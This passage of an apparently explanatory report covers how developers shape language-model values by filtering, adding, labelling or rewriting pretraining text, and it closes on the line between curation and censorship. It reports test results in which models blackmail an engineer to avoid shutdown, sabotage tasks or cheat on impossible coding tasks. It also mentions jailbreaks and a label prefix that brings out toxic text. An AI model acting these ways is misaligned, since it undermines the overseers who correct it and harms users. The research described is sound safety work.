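The most surprising result came after post-training, when the misbehaviour rate of the model that had read bad examples throughout training fell from 51% to 21%, well below the unfiltered model's 34%. The team suggests that this model had formed a clearer idea of misbehaviour, which made it easier to correct, as in the 4chan experiment. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model given bad examples only in midtraining still had a rate of 42% after post-training. It had also read a great deal about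 misbehaviour, though only about a tenth as much, and later in training. If the result holds for other models, developers should worry more about midtraining data than about old science fiction in the web crawl.

These figures may exaggerate the benefit of both filtering and addition, because the unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards picking options in one position. The team asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%, and a partial bias pulls the score towards 50%. The questions also measure only what a model says it would do, and a model that answers correctly can still behave differently when it has work to finish and tools to use.

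Even the questions without matching documents resembled the training stories, since both dealt with the dangers that AI-safety researchers write about. The team also added classic novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but these less similar stories helped far less than the targeted documents.

The blocklist removed accounts of AI systems but left in nearly all the insults, frauds and racist pamphlets, which is the most important limit on applying these results to undesired human behaviour. A model playing an AI assistant is probably more likely to imitate the AI systems in its training text than the swindlers, so the results can't show what deleting stories about swindlers would do.

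### Comments on harmful human text

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* comes closer to human behaviour. It used a classifier to rate the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), and counted those rated 3 or more as harmful. These made up 5.5% of the tokens. One model, with three billion parameters, learned nothing from the harmful documents. Another was trained on them after a language model had inserted short first-person comments into them and into an equal amount of harmless text. The comments averaged 53 tokens and judged the preceding text by a written list of values, called a constitution.

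A further test gave the models moral dilemmas that the comments had not targeted. In one, an AI system discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug, and must either report them or hide them so that patients can still get it. Adding comments from the start of pretraining cut the share of risky choices by about 18 percentage points compared with a model trained on the plain corpus. Neither filtering nor adding the comments only in midtraining produced such an improvement.

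This conflicts with *Alignment Pretraining*, in which documents added late worked nearly as well as documents added throughout. The results may differ because that paper's late documents described situations very like the test questions, while the comments had to teach general values that the model could apply to an unfamiliar dilemma. Starting early also helped more at larger scale, beating midtraining by about 4 points in a smaller model and 19 in the larger one.

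A further test suggests that removing bad examples can make added material less effective. The team trained a smaller model on the comments but prevented it from learning the harmful documents they discussed. This model followed the constitution little better than one trained on the plain corpus. A comment on a cruel remark probably teaches a model little if it hasn't learned to predict the remark. The good examples in *Alignment Pretraining* didn't have this problem, because each document also described the temptation.

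The gains on the dilemmas appeared only when the example answers used in post-training came from the same process as the comments and expressed the same values in a similar style. With ordinary example answers, the model trained on comments gained little. Adding good text to the corpus may therefore achieve little unless the developer who adds it, or one with the same aims, also controls post-training.

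### From answers to actions

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how Anthropic's models behaved when they could take actions. In one simulation, a model working inside a fictional company could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Earlier safety training had consisted mostly of conversations without tools. The team concluded that in unfamiliar situations the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining about AI systems in dramatic stories. In a sabotage test, for example, Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

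The team then generated stories about AI systems that followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave and why. The stories weren't about blackmail or modelled on the tests, but 14 million tokens of them significantly reduced misbehaviour. A larger set of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for successful responses. Fiction had done much less in *Alignment Pretraining*, whose team suspected its models might be too small to apply lessons from everyday stories to high-stakes decisions.

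Examples of good conduct worked much better when they included reasons. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted temptations very like those in the tests. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Expanding this data to 85 million tokens lowered the rate to about 1%. The team matched that with only 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant gave careful advice to users facing a dilemma. These conversations also improved the model's behaviour in a wider set of tests more than the transcripts resembling the original tests did.

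Those results cover adding text but not deleting it, and the company was testing its own models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from a model similar to OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents from *Alignment Pretraining*, another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, but gave them no safety training.

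On the original two-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together than in *Alignment Pretraining*. On more realistic conversations, the good and bad documents usually had similar effects, and the copies trained on them did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. The copy trained on bad documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being, while the one trained on good documents did better on a blackmail test. When the copies worked as agents, for example on impossible coding tasks that tempted them to cheat, their average results were too close to distinguish.

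OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may simply have made questions of AI conduct more prominent to the model. If so, a developer who deletes descriptions of AI misbehaviour could lose some of that benefit. It may also matter that Anthropic's documents described the character that its later training reinforced, while OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

### How well added values survive

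Companies train a model on many other things after midtraining, so a value added during midtraining is useful only if it survives. Two studies of compassion for animals, a subject that safety training mostly ignores, suggest that such a value can fade quickly. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked good decisions with concern for animals. It scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The comparison favours the documents because they supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

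The kind of later training also matters. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a model that had been trained on compassion documents and scored 60.2% on the English questions in a later version of the test. After training on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, its score fell to 35.7%. After training on the same number of coding examples instead, its score was 65.2%, which isn't significantly different from the starting score. Their explanation is that general conversation uses the same parts of the model as values do, while code mostly uses others.

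The score may have fallen because the model gave plainer answers, not because it became less compassionate. Another model judged each answer by the considerations it raised, so plainer answers could also explain why scores on broader moral questions in English fell. Seawell and colleagues also didn't test a model that had never been trained on the compassion documents, so it's hard to say how much of the original effect was left.

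Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that a few contrary examples can override added documents. They invented a world in which an AI system assigns crews to trading ships, and trained a large model on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter for doing so fairly. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning decisions (2%) with ones that put price above the charter reduced this to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, which is a good reason to distrust tests that only ask a model what it values.

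That experiment is harsher than ordinary post-training, because the other 98% of decisions gave the model no evidence about which motive to prefer, while a real developer would include many examples that supported the intended values. But the charter documents also had a limited effect when the fine-tuning was consistent. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples, and the model followed those clauses 53% of the time, up from 19% without the documents. Most of their tests used a single training run, and they expect leading companies to have better methods.

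Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found a more durable effect in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They made six copies of a partly trained model with a billion parameters and gave each a different final 500 million tokens of pretraining. One copy was trained on ordinary web text, and another on harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and criticism of those answers. After the same supervised fine-tuning, the two refused harmful requests about equally often. Preference training aimed at general quality then cut the refusal rate by 32 points for the copy trained on web text, but by 24 for the copy trained on criticised answers.

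The criticised answers gave this protection only if they came last in training, and it almost disappeared when they made up a very small share of the model's training text. A third copy, trained on discussions of how AI systems should behave, gained little or no protection. Bad examples with criticism attached therefore preserved refusals better than statements of good values did. However, a model can keep refusing harmful requests while its other values change.

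Developers may also be able to teach models good conduct in post-training alone. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic situations improved results on dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. A company that can achieve this in post-training has less need to remove or add examples earlier in training, unless outsiders can download the model and retrain it.

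Overall, adding good examples has worked better than deleting bad ones in studies comparing the two. But there are few such studies, and they mostly use small models answering multiple-choice questions.

### Choosing good examples means choosing values

A developer who adds good examples has to decide what counts as good, and the method works for almost any answer. Baines and colleagues also trained a model on documents that favoured profit over the charter, and it chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, almost the same success rate as with training on the charter. *Model spec midtraining* (2026) reports that two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values if the documents they were trained on earlier explain the same behaviour differently. In Anthropic's tests of this method, adding the documents beat fine-tuning alone with anything from 1,250 to 80,000 examples.

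Such choices quickly become political, as the 80 answers for GPT-3 show. According to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), the positions behind them drew largely on American and international human rights law and on Western movements for equality. The model was meant to oppose violence and unhealthy standards of beauty, and to stay nonpartisan unless human rights or the law were at stake. Many people would accept most of these positions, but political opponents often disagree about what human rights require.

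Solaiman and Dennison acknowledged that they had used a single cultural lens, and wrote that the power to decide how models should behave everywhere "cannot rest in any one entity". But OpenAI's data policy prevented them from publishing the 70 general questions and their answers, apart from a couple of sample questions. One sample was "Why doesn't San Francisco build more housing?" People in that city answer it very differently depending on their politics, and outsiders can't check which answer GPT-3 learned.

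Adding only factual documents still involves choosing which values to promote. Northen and Wang (2026), in *Teach reality, not ethics*, built a corpus from real scientific papers about how people, and AI systems themselves, depend on living systems. They describe its claims as empirical and say they avoided teaching values directly. After one model was trained on the corpus, its harmful decisions fell from 70 out of 300 to none in a test that used instructions and threats to push it to damage ecosystems. A similar corpus without the ecological content brought no such improvement in a smaller model. Every document may be accurate, but Northen and Wang chose the subject because they wanted the model to protect nature. A corpus of equally accurate papers on the benefits of mining might make a model less protective of it.

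Brazilek and Tidmarsh used more openly persuasive documents, which repeatedly associated concern for animals with efficiency, innovation and the practice of respected institutions but never told the model to care about animals. Appeals to authority worked especially well. A ministry could use the same template to associate loyalty to the government with competence, without deleting any critical articles.

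Additions are easier to inspect than deletions in one respect, because the developer can publish exactly what it added. *Alignment Pretraining* released its synthetic documents, but there are nearly 15 million of them, and nobody will read more than a small sample. Critics would learn more from the instructions given to the models that wrote the documents, because those instructions are short enough to debate line by line.

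## Labelling and rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

A developer can also keep a harmful document in the corpus and change what the model learns from it. The inserted comments in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* were one way to do this. A simpler way is to attach a short label that shows the model which passages are harmful. Another is to have a language model rewrite the document to remove the abuse but keep the information. Developers still use plain removal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes software that removed "not safe for work" material from a pretraining corpus and scrubbed sensitive personal details.

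### Marking sentences as good or bad

Korbak, Shi and colleagues tested a form of labelling called conditional training in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They scored every sentence in the corpus with a toxicity classifier, then put a "good" marker before each sentence that scored as acceptable and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model learned to predict both the text and the markers.

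In the forum thread about the bicycle brake, "Did you even read the manual?" might get the bad marker and "Turn the barrel adjuster" the good one. To predict such text well, the model has to learn which sentences tend to follow each marker. It learns *p*(sentence | earlier text, marker), where an ordinary model learns only *p*(sentence | earlier text). When someone later uses the model, the developer puts the good marker in front of the reply, so the model draws on:

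*p*(reply | prompt, good).

The model can still sneer, but sneering is improbable after that marker.

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. The average toxicity of the models' output was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training on labelled text. The same classifier assigned the labels and scored the output, so the result doesn't show whether the model avoided abuse that the classifier misses. Models given the labels only in the last half or tenth of training did worse. Deleting the worst documents also reduced unwanted output substantially, but in two of the study's three tasks, which concerned personal information and badly formatted code, it reduced general ability more than any other method.

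The protection was incomplete. Another model wrote prompts meant to provoke offensive replies, building on its most successful ones over ten rounds. The replies were still becoming more toxic at the end.

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, used labels in plain English. They split the corpus into 2,000-token samples and scored each for toxicity with Perspective API. They put a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" before most samples that scored at least 0.5 (4% of the corpus), and a sentence marking the text as non-toxic before most that scored below 0.1. They then gave each model about 100,000 prompts and measured the share that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. Labelling cut that share by 61% compared with ordinary training, while replacing the toxic samples with harmless ones cut it by 17%.

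Nearly all of this improvement depended on putting the non-toxic label in front of the prompt. Without the label, the reduction was about 54 percentage points smaller, which would make labelling less effective than deletion. In this experiment, training on the filtered corpus also improved the models' ability to detect bias by 2.5%, slightly more than the 1.3% gain from training on labels, perhaps because the team had replaced the text it removed. When it deleted whole documents without replacing them, detection fell by 8%.

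Labels also create a risk that deletion doesn't. Prabhumoye and colleagues point out that anyone who puts the toxic label in front of a prompt will get toxic text. A company that runs its own model can block that label, but it can't stop people who download the model from using the label.

### Reading abuse without learning to write it

*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this weakness by changing the training penalty. A classifier first marks the risky tokens. For these tokens, the method replaces the usual penalty, −log *p*, with either zero, so the model isn't trained to produce them, or −log(1 − *p*), which grows with *p*, the probability the model gives the token. The risky tokens remain in the context, and the model is still trained to predict the harmless text that follows them. A model can more easily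 predict "Please don't talk to her like that" if it has recognised the insult that came before.

The team continued training Olmo-1B on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of which came from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. Models trained with either penalty were better at recognising toxic comments than a model trained on the same documents in the ordinary way, and the text they wrote was less toxic. A model that had seen only the non-toxic sentences from Reddit recognised toxicity no better than before. The second penalty also made the model slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts.

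This result seems to conflict with *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, where comments on harmful documents taught a model little once the team stopped it from learning the documents themselves. Recognising an insult may be easier for a model than adopting a set of values. Both experiments used small models, so it's too early to tell whether this explains the difference.

### Five steps from scoring to steering

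Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest test of labelling and rewriting together in *Safety Pretraining*. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on a corpus of 600 billion tokens, which they altered in five steps.

1. **Scoring.** GPT-4o-mini scored sample pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Two cheaper classifiers then scored the whole corpus, and the team used the higher of the two scores because it wanted to miss as little harmful text as possible.
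2. **Filtering.** The team set aside the text that scored 0, which the model could learn from as it was.
3. **Rewriting.** Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion parameters, rewrote text that scored 1 to 3 for middle-school pupils, as podcasts, textbook chapters or conversations between parent and child. Its instructions were to keep the ideas, explain why each sensitive one was sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context. The SafeWeb dataset of rewritten text came to more than 100 billion tokens.
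4. **Refusals and moral lessons.** Text that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines and says why. The team also had these dialogues turned into articles like those on educational websites. In effect, this step adds newly written good examples.
5. **Tagging.** Software inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe text, at a rate of 5% of its length, and never in safe text.

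Unlike Korbak and colleagues' markers, the tags can appear anywhere in a harmful passage. A well-trained model therefore gives a tag a probability of roughly 5% throughout such a passage and almost zero elsewhere, so this probability can be used to detect harmful text as the model writes. A program keeps several draft continuations, checks how likely the tag is to come next in each, and discards the half with the highest probabilities. It then keeps the most fluent of the rest and repeats the process for the next token.

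To measure the effect, Maini and colleagues gave every model the same post-training, including safety training, and then fine-tuned each one on school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on harmless data like this often weakens a model's refusals. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that each model carried out after the fine-tuning. Each row from the third onwards adds something to the row above.

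| Training text | Attack success | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% | |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| With rewritten text | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| With refusals | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| With moral lessons | 23.0% | −2.1 |
| With steering by the warning tag | 8.3% | −14.7 |

Deleting everything unsafe made the model easier to misuse, but rewriting more than made up for this. The paper's text says that moral lessons brought the largest gain and gives the resulting rate as 20.0%. Its chart shows 23.0%, and with either figure, rewriting and refusals each brought a larger gain. O'Brien and colleagues cite two other experiments in which filtering out toxic or harmful text sometimes left safety-trained models less robust to attack.

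Nearly half of the total improvement came from steering, which is applied while the model is in use. Someone who downloads the model and generates text in the ordinary way, without steering, gets a 23% attack success rate. The tags also had to be present from pretraining. When the team introduced them only in post-training, the attack success rate after the mathematics training was about 30%.

The fall from 38.8% to 8.3% also applies only to models that had been fine-tuned on mathematics. Before that fine-tuning, the rates were 1.6% for the ordinary model and 0.7% for the altered one, or zero with steering. On this test, a company that never lets anyone retrain its model would gain little from altering the corpus.

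Whether rewriting preserves knowledge is less clear. Maini and colleagues say that training only on safe text risks losing facts, but their safe-only model scored 34.6% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 33.0% for the model with rewritten text and 35.2% for the one trained on unaltered text. A follow-up by several of the same researchers, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), reports the opposite result on TriviaQA. They started adding the rewritten text, refusals and tags at different points in training. The model that had them from the beginning scored 12.7%, compared with 6.0% for one trained only on safe text. Average scores across seven tests were within about a point of each other.

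Sam and colleagues again found that the safe-only base model was the least safe. Steering by tags worked best when the tags were there from the start, though the model then refused slightly more harmless requests. Without steering, training on safe text alone for the first 20% to 60% of pretraining usually worked better. Models whose altered text began later also saw less of it, but safety didn't rise steadily with the amount, so the timing itself probably matters.

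### One passage treated in three ways

Suppose the racist pamphlet from the 1920s contains this invented passage: "The Italian is a criminal by blood. Judge Pell's court proves it, for seven in ten of the men he sentenced last year were Italians." A developer could treat it in three ways.

- **Deletion** leaves nothing.
- **Labelling** leaves both sentences as they are, with a marker for harmful text in front of each.
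- **Rewriting** might produce: "About a hundred years ago, some writers said that Italian immigrants were born criminals. This was untrue and hurtful, and we study it so that we can recognise unfair ideas about groups of people."

One passage hardly affects a model, so the predictions in the table are for a developer who treats all such passages the same way. They are based on how the methods work.

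| Later request | After deletion | After labelling | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what such pamphlets claimed | Can repeat what surviving histories say | Can give the claims in their original terms | Can give the main claim and call it false |
| Explain how they argued | Knows only what the histories mention | Can describe the use of court figures | May not know about the court figures |
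| Judge a modern post that cites prison statistics as proof of inherited criminality | May see only statistics | Has the best chance of noticing the resemblance | May notice the claim but miss the method |
| Write a new passage in the same style | Can piece one together from other text | Can do it well if someone supplies the harmful marker | Can piece one together, but has often read that the claim is false |

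Labelling gives a historian the most useful model, provided that the steering isn't too strict. A program that discards every draft likely to contain the warning tag would also discard an accurate quotation from the pamphlet, so no user would see the quotation even though the model had learned it.

Rewriting suits a reader who wants a short, accurate warning. It would be more useful if the rewriter kept Judge Pell in the text and explained what was wrong with the statistic, for example that one court's sentences are not evidence about heredity. The method allows this, but a rewriter told to write for twelve-year-olds is less likely to do it.

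### Having each model clean its successor's corpus

*Building Safer AI from the Ground Up* (Clarke, 2024) proposed that an existing model estimate how likely each document is to show an unwanted behaviour such as deception. The developer would delete documents that scored above a high threshold and have the model revise those above a lower one. Clarke estimated that this would cost about 4.3% as much as training a model like GPT-3. If a model can do this once, it could do it again for each new generation of models. Clarke built a small demonstration of the editing but trained no model on the result, and he conceded that a model trained without examples of deception might become worse at detecting it.

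Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, made the repetition explicit. A developer trains a model, has it score every document in its own corpus against a written constitution, deletes the documents that fail, trains a new model on the rest, and starts again. This version deletes documents without revising them, although Young also suggests a gentler one that makes disfavoured documents rarer. The process must eventually stop because the corpus can only shrink. If each round removes a share *p* of the remaining harmful documents, the share left after *n* rounds is:

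(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 0.8, two rounds leave 4%. In Young's more cautious example, the second round catches only half of what remains, which leaves 10%.

The formula assumes that each round finds documents that the last one missed. A model that can't detect politely worded racism will miss it every time, and if later models have the same flaw, further rounds won't remove it either. Wrong deletions could still accumulate. If each round deleted 2% of the remaining harmless documents, ten rounds would delete about 18% of the original harmless documents.

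Young also gives an upper limit on how much useful text the process would remove, but the limit is too low. Suppose a corpus has 100 harmful documents and 100 useful ones, and 50 documents are both. Deleting those 50 removes half of the harmful documents and half of the useful ones, but Young's formula puts the maximum loss of useful documents at a quarter.

The process ends with a corpus that the model trained on it fully approves of, a definition that an empty corpus would also meet. Young acknowledges that the process guarantees consistency but not good values, since a flawed constitution would produce an equally consistent corpus.

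Young ran no experiments. Maini and colleagues tested only one round, using models from other families to score and rewrite the text. The nearest precedent Young cites is Meta's reported use of Llama 2 to filter training data for Llama 3, which nobody has studied as a form of repeated curation. It is therefore unknown whether a second round helps, or whether training on cleaner text makes a model better or worse at judging harmful text. Young expects such a model to detect abuse more easily because abuse would be unfamiliar. That is plausible for slurs, but Longpre and colleagues' most heavily filtered model was the worst at detecting disguised abuse, which later rounds would need to catch.

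### Objections to labels and rewrites

Labelling text as harmful requires the same judgement as deleting it. If Perspective API scores a harmless post in African American English as toxic, a curator who relies on that score makes the same mistake whether they label the post or delete it. Steering the model away from text labelled toxic then also teaches it to avoid that way of writing.

The scoring instructions in *Safety Pretraining* give 2 points to brief, indirect mentions of political or religious beliefs, so the civil essay on immigration would probably qualify for rewriting as a lesson for children. Their worked example is a sentence saying that "we should overthrow the government" because it is corrupt and doesn't care about people. It scores 4, which would make it material for a refusal. The score doesn't depend on which government the writer means, so a dissident writing the same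 sentence under a dictatorship would also get a 4.

Mislabelling a text does less damage than wrongly deleting it. If a woman's testimony that quotes her violent husband is mislabelled as harmful, it remains in the corpus, and the model can still learn from it how such men control their wives. The damage from a wrong rewrite falls somewhere in between, depending on what the rewriter leaves out.

Critics can fairly say that some rewrites falsify their sources. One of Maini and colleagues' examples rewrites a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The original says that the victims were Black and that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a child asks a parent about a picture of "some people hanging from trees". The printed excerpt adds the trees and omits the place, the date, the victims' race and the souvenir trade, although the parent does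 mention racism. A textbook can paraphrase a source without falsifying it, but it normally names the source. A developer could answer much of this objection by naming the source in each rewrite and keeping a labelled copy of the original in the corpus.

Rewriting also spreads the rewriter's habits and opinions. One fairly small model produced the 100 billion tokens of SafeWeb, and all of them reflect how that model treats race, crime and religion. Maini and colleagues had rejected the same model as a scorer because it rated harmless text as harmful. For example, it gave a cheerful article about robotic sunglasses 4 points for suggesting self-harm. Choosing among several writing styles varies the tone but not the underlying judgement. If each generation of models rewrote the corpus for the next, a slight slant could grow with every round, and each version would be further removed from the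 originals that might reveal it.

Defenders of labels reply that people can inspect and reverse them. A developer can publish the corpus with its labels, and a critic can count how often they are applied to one dialect or political party. Another developer can remove or replace the labels without recovering any lost text. Young makes a similar argument for repeated curation, which lets auditors read samples of the documents each model kept and rejected. This is easier than interpreting the model's weights.

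This is a good reason to prefer labels to deletion, but only if the labelled data is published. Maini and colleagues released their classifier and their rewritten datasets, and their source was a public web corpus, so anyone can compare the original text with the rewritten version. Labels in a company's private corpus are as hidden from outsiders as its deletions. Changing labels after training does not affect the existing model, and most critics can't afford a new pretraining run. The only easy reversal is to put the harmful marker in front of a prompt, and the people most likely to want that are those who want the abusive text.

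## Where curation ends and censorship begins

A developer who deletes a racist pamphlet from a training corpus, or has a model rewrite it for schoolchildren, keeps some ideas from the users of the model trained on that corpus. Critics call this censorship. Whether they are right depends on the definition, and definitions differ mainly over who can be a censor.

### Three definitions

*Censorship* (2014), an entry in *The Encyclopedia of Political Thought*, traces the word to the Roman office of censor, which dates from 443 BC. The censor counted the citizens and could demote those he thought morally unworthy. The entry defines censorship as the suppression or changing of speech or writing "considered to be harmful to the public good". The definition therefore covers rewriting as well as deletion.

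**The narrow sense** limits censorship to state coercion through bans, punishments, licences or threats. Under this definition, a company that voluntarily drops a forum from its corpus is not a censor. The definition singles out the most dangerous authority, since a company can't imprison anyone and its customers can leave. But it excludes cases that most people would call censorship. The book chapter *Free Speech and Non-State Censors* describes how employers supported blacklists during America's red scare. People on those lists could lose their livelihoods for their opinions, even though no official had forbidden them to speak.

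**The wide sense** of censorship includes suppression of ideas by any authority. The Columbia Electronic Encyclopedia (2024) names governments, religious bodies and "occasionally" a powerful private group. This definition covers the blacklists, but it needs a limit, because a magazine editor who rejects a poem also has some authority. The limit is presumably how far the authority's power reaches. The poet can try another magazine, but a blacklisted writer may find that every employer uses the same list.

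**The human-rights test** asks whether a restriction on expression is justified, whatever one calls it. It comes from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most states have joined, which protects the freedom to seek and receive information as well as to impart it. A restriction has to meet three conditions:

- **Legality:** a law states the restriction clearly enough for people to know what it forbids.
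- **Legitimate aim:** the restriction protects other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.
- **Necessity and proportionality:** no milder measure would work, and the restriction does not cost more in lost expression than the aim is worth.

The treaty binds states, but a company can hold itself to the same standard. Anyone can read the C4 blocklist, so it would do well on clarity, but it would do badly on proportionality because it removed a whole page for a single listed word. A filter for "harmful content" with no published definition would fail the first test, clarity.

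Deleting a page from a training corpus leaves the page on the web and its author unpunished, but the model's users lose out and may never learn that the page exists. Filtering a corpus is therefore more like a library choosing not to stock a book than a ban on printing it. The comparison becomes less reassuring as people rely more on models for information. Ball and Hackemann cite a survey of six countries in which weekly use of generative AI rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025, and looking for information was the main use.

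### Techniques that serve any purpose

Ball and Hackemann start from a common definition of alignment as making AI systems behave "in line with human intentions and values", which doesn't specify whose intentions and values. The technique that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from describing a massacre. Ball and Hackemann distinguish censorship, which makes information unavailable, from manipulation, which distorts what users are told. Deleting training data can do both. If a developer removes only the critical articles about a minister, the model will still answer questions about the minister, but with flattering answers.

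Their comparison of the three places where a developer can intervene explains who is able to misuse each one.

| | Pretraining filtering | Post-training | Run-time control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The whole training pipeline | The model's weights | The running service |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
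| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

The cost of pretraining keeps out small actors, but not the governments and large companies that would gain most from a lasting change. According to Ball and Hackemann, word lists work well for removing particular facts or events. Removing a viewpoint takes a classifier and more skill, though better language models are making this easier.

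All alignment suppresses or alters something, so misuse needs a definition that separates it from ordinary use. Societies disagree about, for example, where free speech ends and hate speech begins. One definition limits misuse to violations of internationally recognised human rights, including freedom of expression and access to information, and to hidden decisions that serve a few powerful actors at users' expense.

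The human-rights part needs something like the Article 19 test, because not every restriction is a violation. The private-interests part is harder to apply than it looks. A company that quietly removes racist forums from its training data to protect its brand is serving a private interest, and its users can't see or contest the decision. But many of those users would rather not see slurs, so it is unclear whether the company is acting at their expense.

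Ball and Hackemann reply to critics on both sides, including some who would stop alignment research altogether because they think adults can decide for themselves what to read. These critics point out that people can write a radical pamphlet in Microsoft Word, and nobody expects Microsoft to check it. They see jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) as a kind of insurance for freedom, like the software that people use to get past national internet controls. Ball and Hackemann answer that poor alignment has already contributed to suicides, that criminals could exploit unrestrained models, and that the stakes will rise as AI systems act with less supervision. Jailbreaks also can't undo the filtering of pretraining data, since they can't extract what a model never learned.

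Other critics think the danger is exaggerated, because a government that wants to censor AI can simply ban a model, and because courts and legislation in democracies restrain both officials and companies. Ball and Hackemann respond that legal protection depends on a strong rule of law and on the state's ability to check what models do, including foreign ones. Governments can indeed ban models, but people would notice a ban more easily than the removal of accounts of a massacre from a model's training data, because the model would give no sign that anything was missing.

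### Five questions and six cases

Five questions separate the cases better than any one definition:

1. Who decides what to remove?
2. What happens to someone who refuses?
3. Is the target conduct or an opinion?
4. Can outsiders see the decision?
5. Where else can people find the material?

Free-speech theory has long distinguished between conduct and opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* notes that a general ordinance against fires in public would probably raise no free-speech concerns, even if it happened to stop a protest. A ban on burning one party's flag would raise such concerns.

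| Case | Who decides | Threat | Target | Openness | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A library chooses which books to buy | Librarians | None | Usually neither | Public catalogue | Other libraries and shops |
| A law requires removal of child abuse images | Legislature | Prosecution | Conduct | Public law | None that is legal |
| A company drops racist forums | The company | None | Both | Often undisclosed | The forums and other models |
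| A state lists forbidden events | Officials | Fines or closure | Facts and opinions | Often secret | Few inside the country |
| An owner changes a model to fit personal politics | The owner | None for users | Opinion | Varies | Other models |
| A government buyer sets conditions | The agency | Loss of business | Depends on the condition | Varies | Other buyers and suppliers |

The state requires the removal of both child abuse images and forbidden events, and backs both demands with threats, so state coercion alone can't be what makes one acceptable and the other not. The difference is in what is removed. An abuse image records a crime against a child, and circulating it continues the harm. Removing it suppresses no opinion, and the law that requires this would pass the human-rights test. A list of forbidden events protects officials from embarrassment, which is not a legitimate aim, and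 a secret list also fails on legality. Ball and Hackemann point to Chinese chatbots that refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

A library has limited money and space, so it has to select. But *Censorship*, an article on Libertarianism.org, says American courts treat the removal of books from public libraries as a category of censorship. A book that a librarian never bought is just as absent from the shelf as one thrown out over its politics, so the objection must be to the reason for its absence. The same distinction applies to training corpora. A developer who gives less weight to badly written web pages is selecting as a library does when it buys books, but one who searches the finished corpus for essays against immigration and removes them is acting like the librarian who throws out books over their politics.

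A company that drops racist forums from its training data is the hardest case. No one threatens the company, and anyone can still read the forums, so in the narrow sense this is not censorship. But the forums contain arguments as well as abuse, and if every large developer excluded the same forums, users would have few alternatives to models trained without them. If an official had hinted that the company's licence depended on dropping the forums, the removal would be state censorship carried out by a private firm.

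### An owner's politics: Grok in 2025

In February 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, briefly blocked answers that named Musk and Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had changed the system prompt (the hidden instructions that precede each conversation) without approval.

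The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that in June Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it said that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier, and that he promised to fix this. In early July, xAI instructed Grok to be "politically incorrect", and it began saying that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok also told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". After Grok then praised Hitler, xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction.

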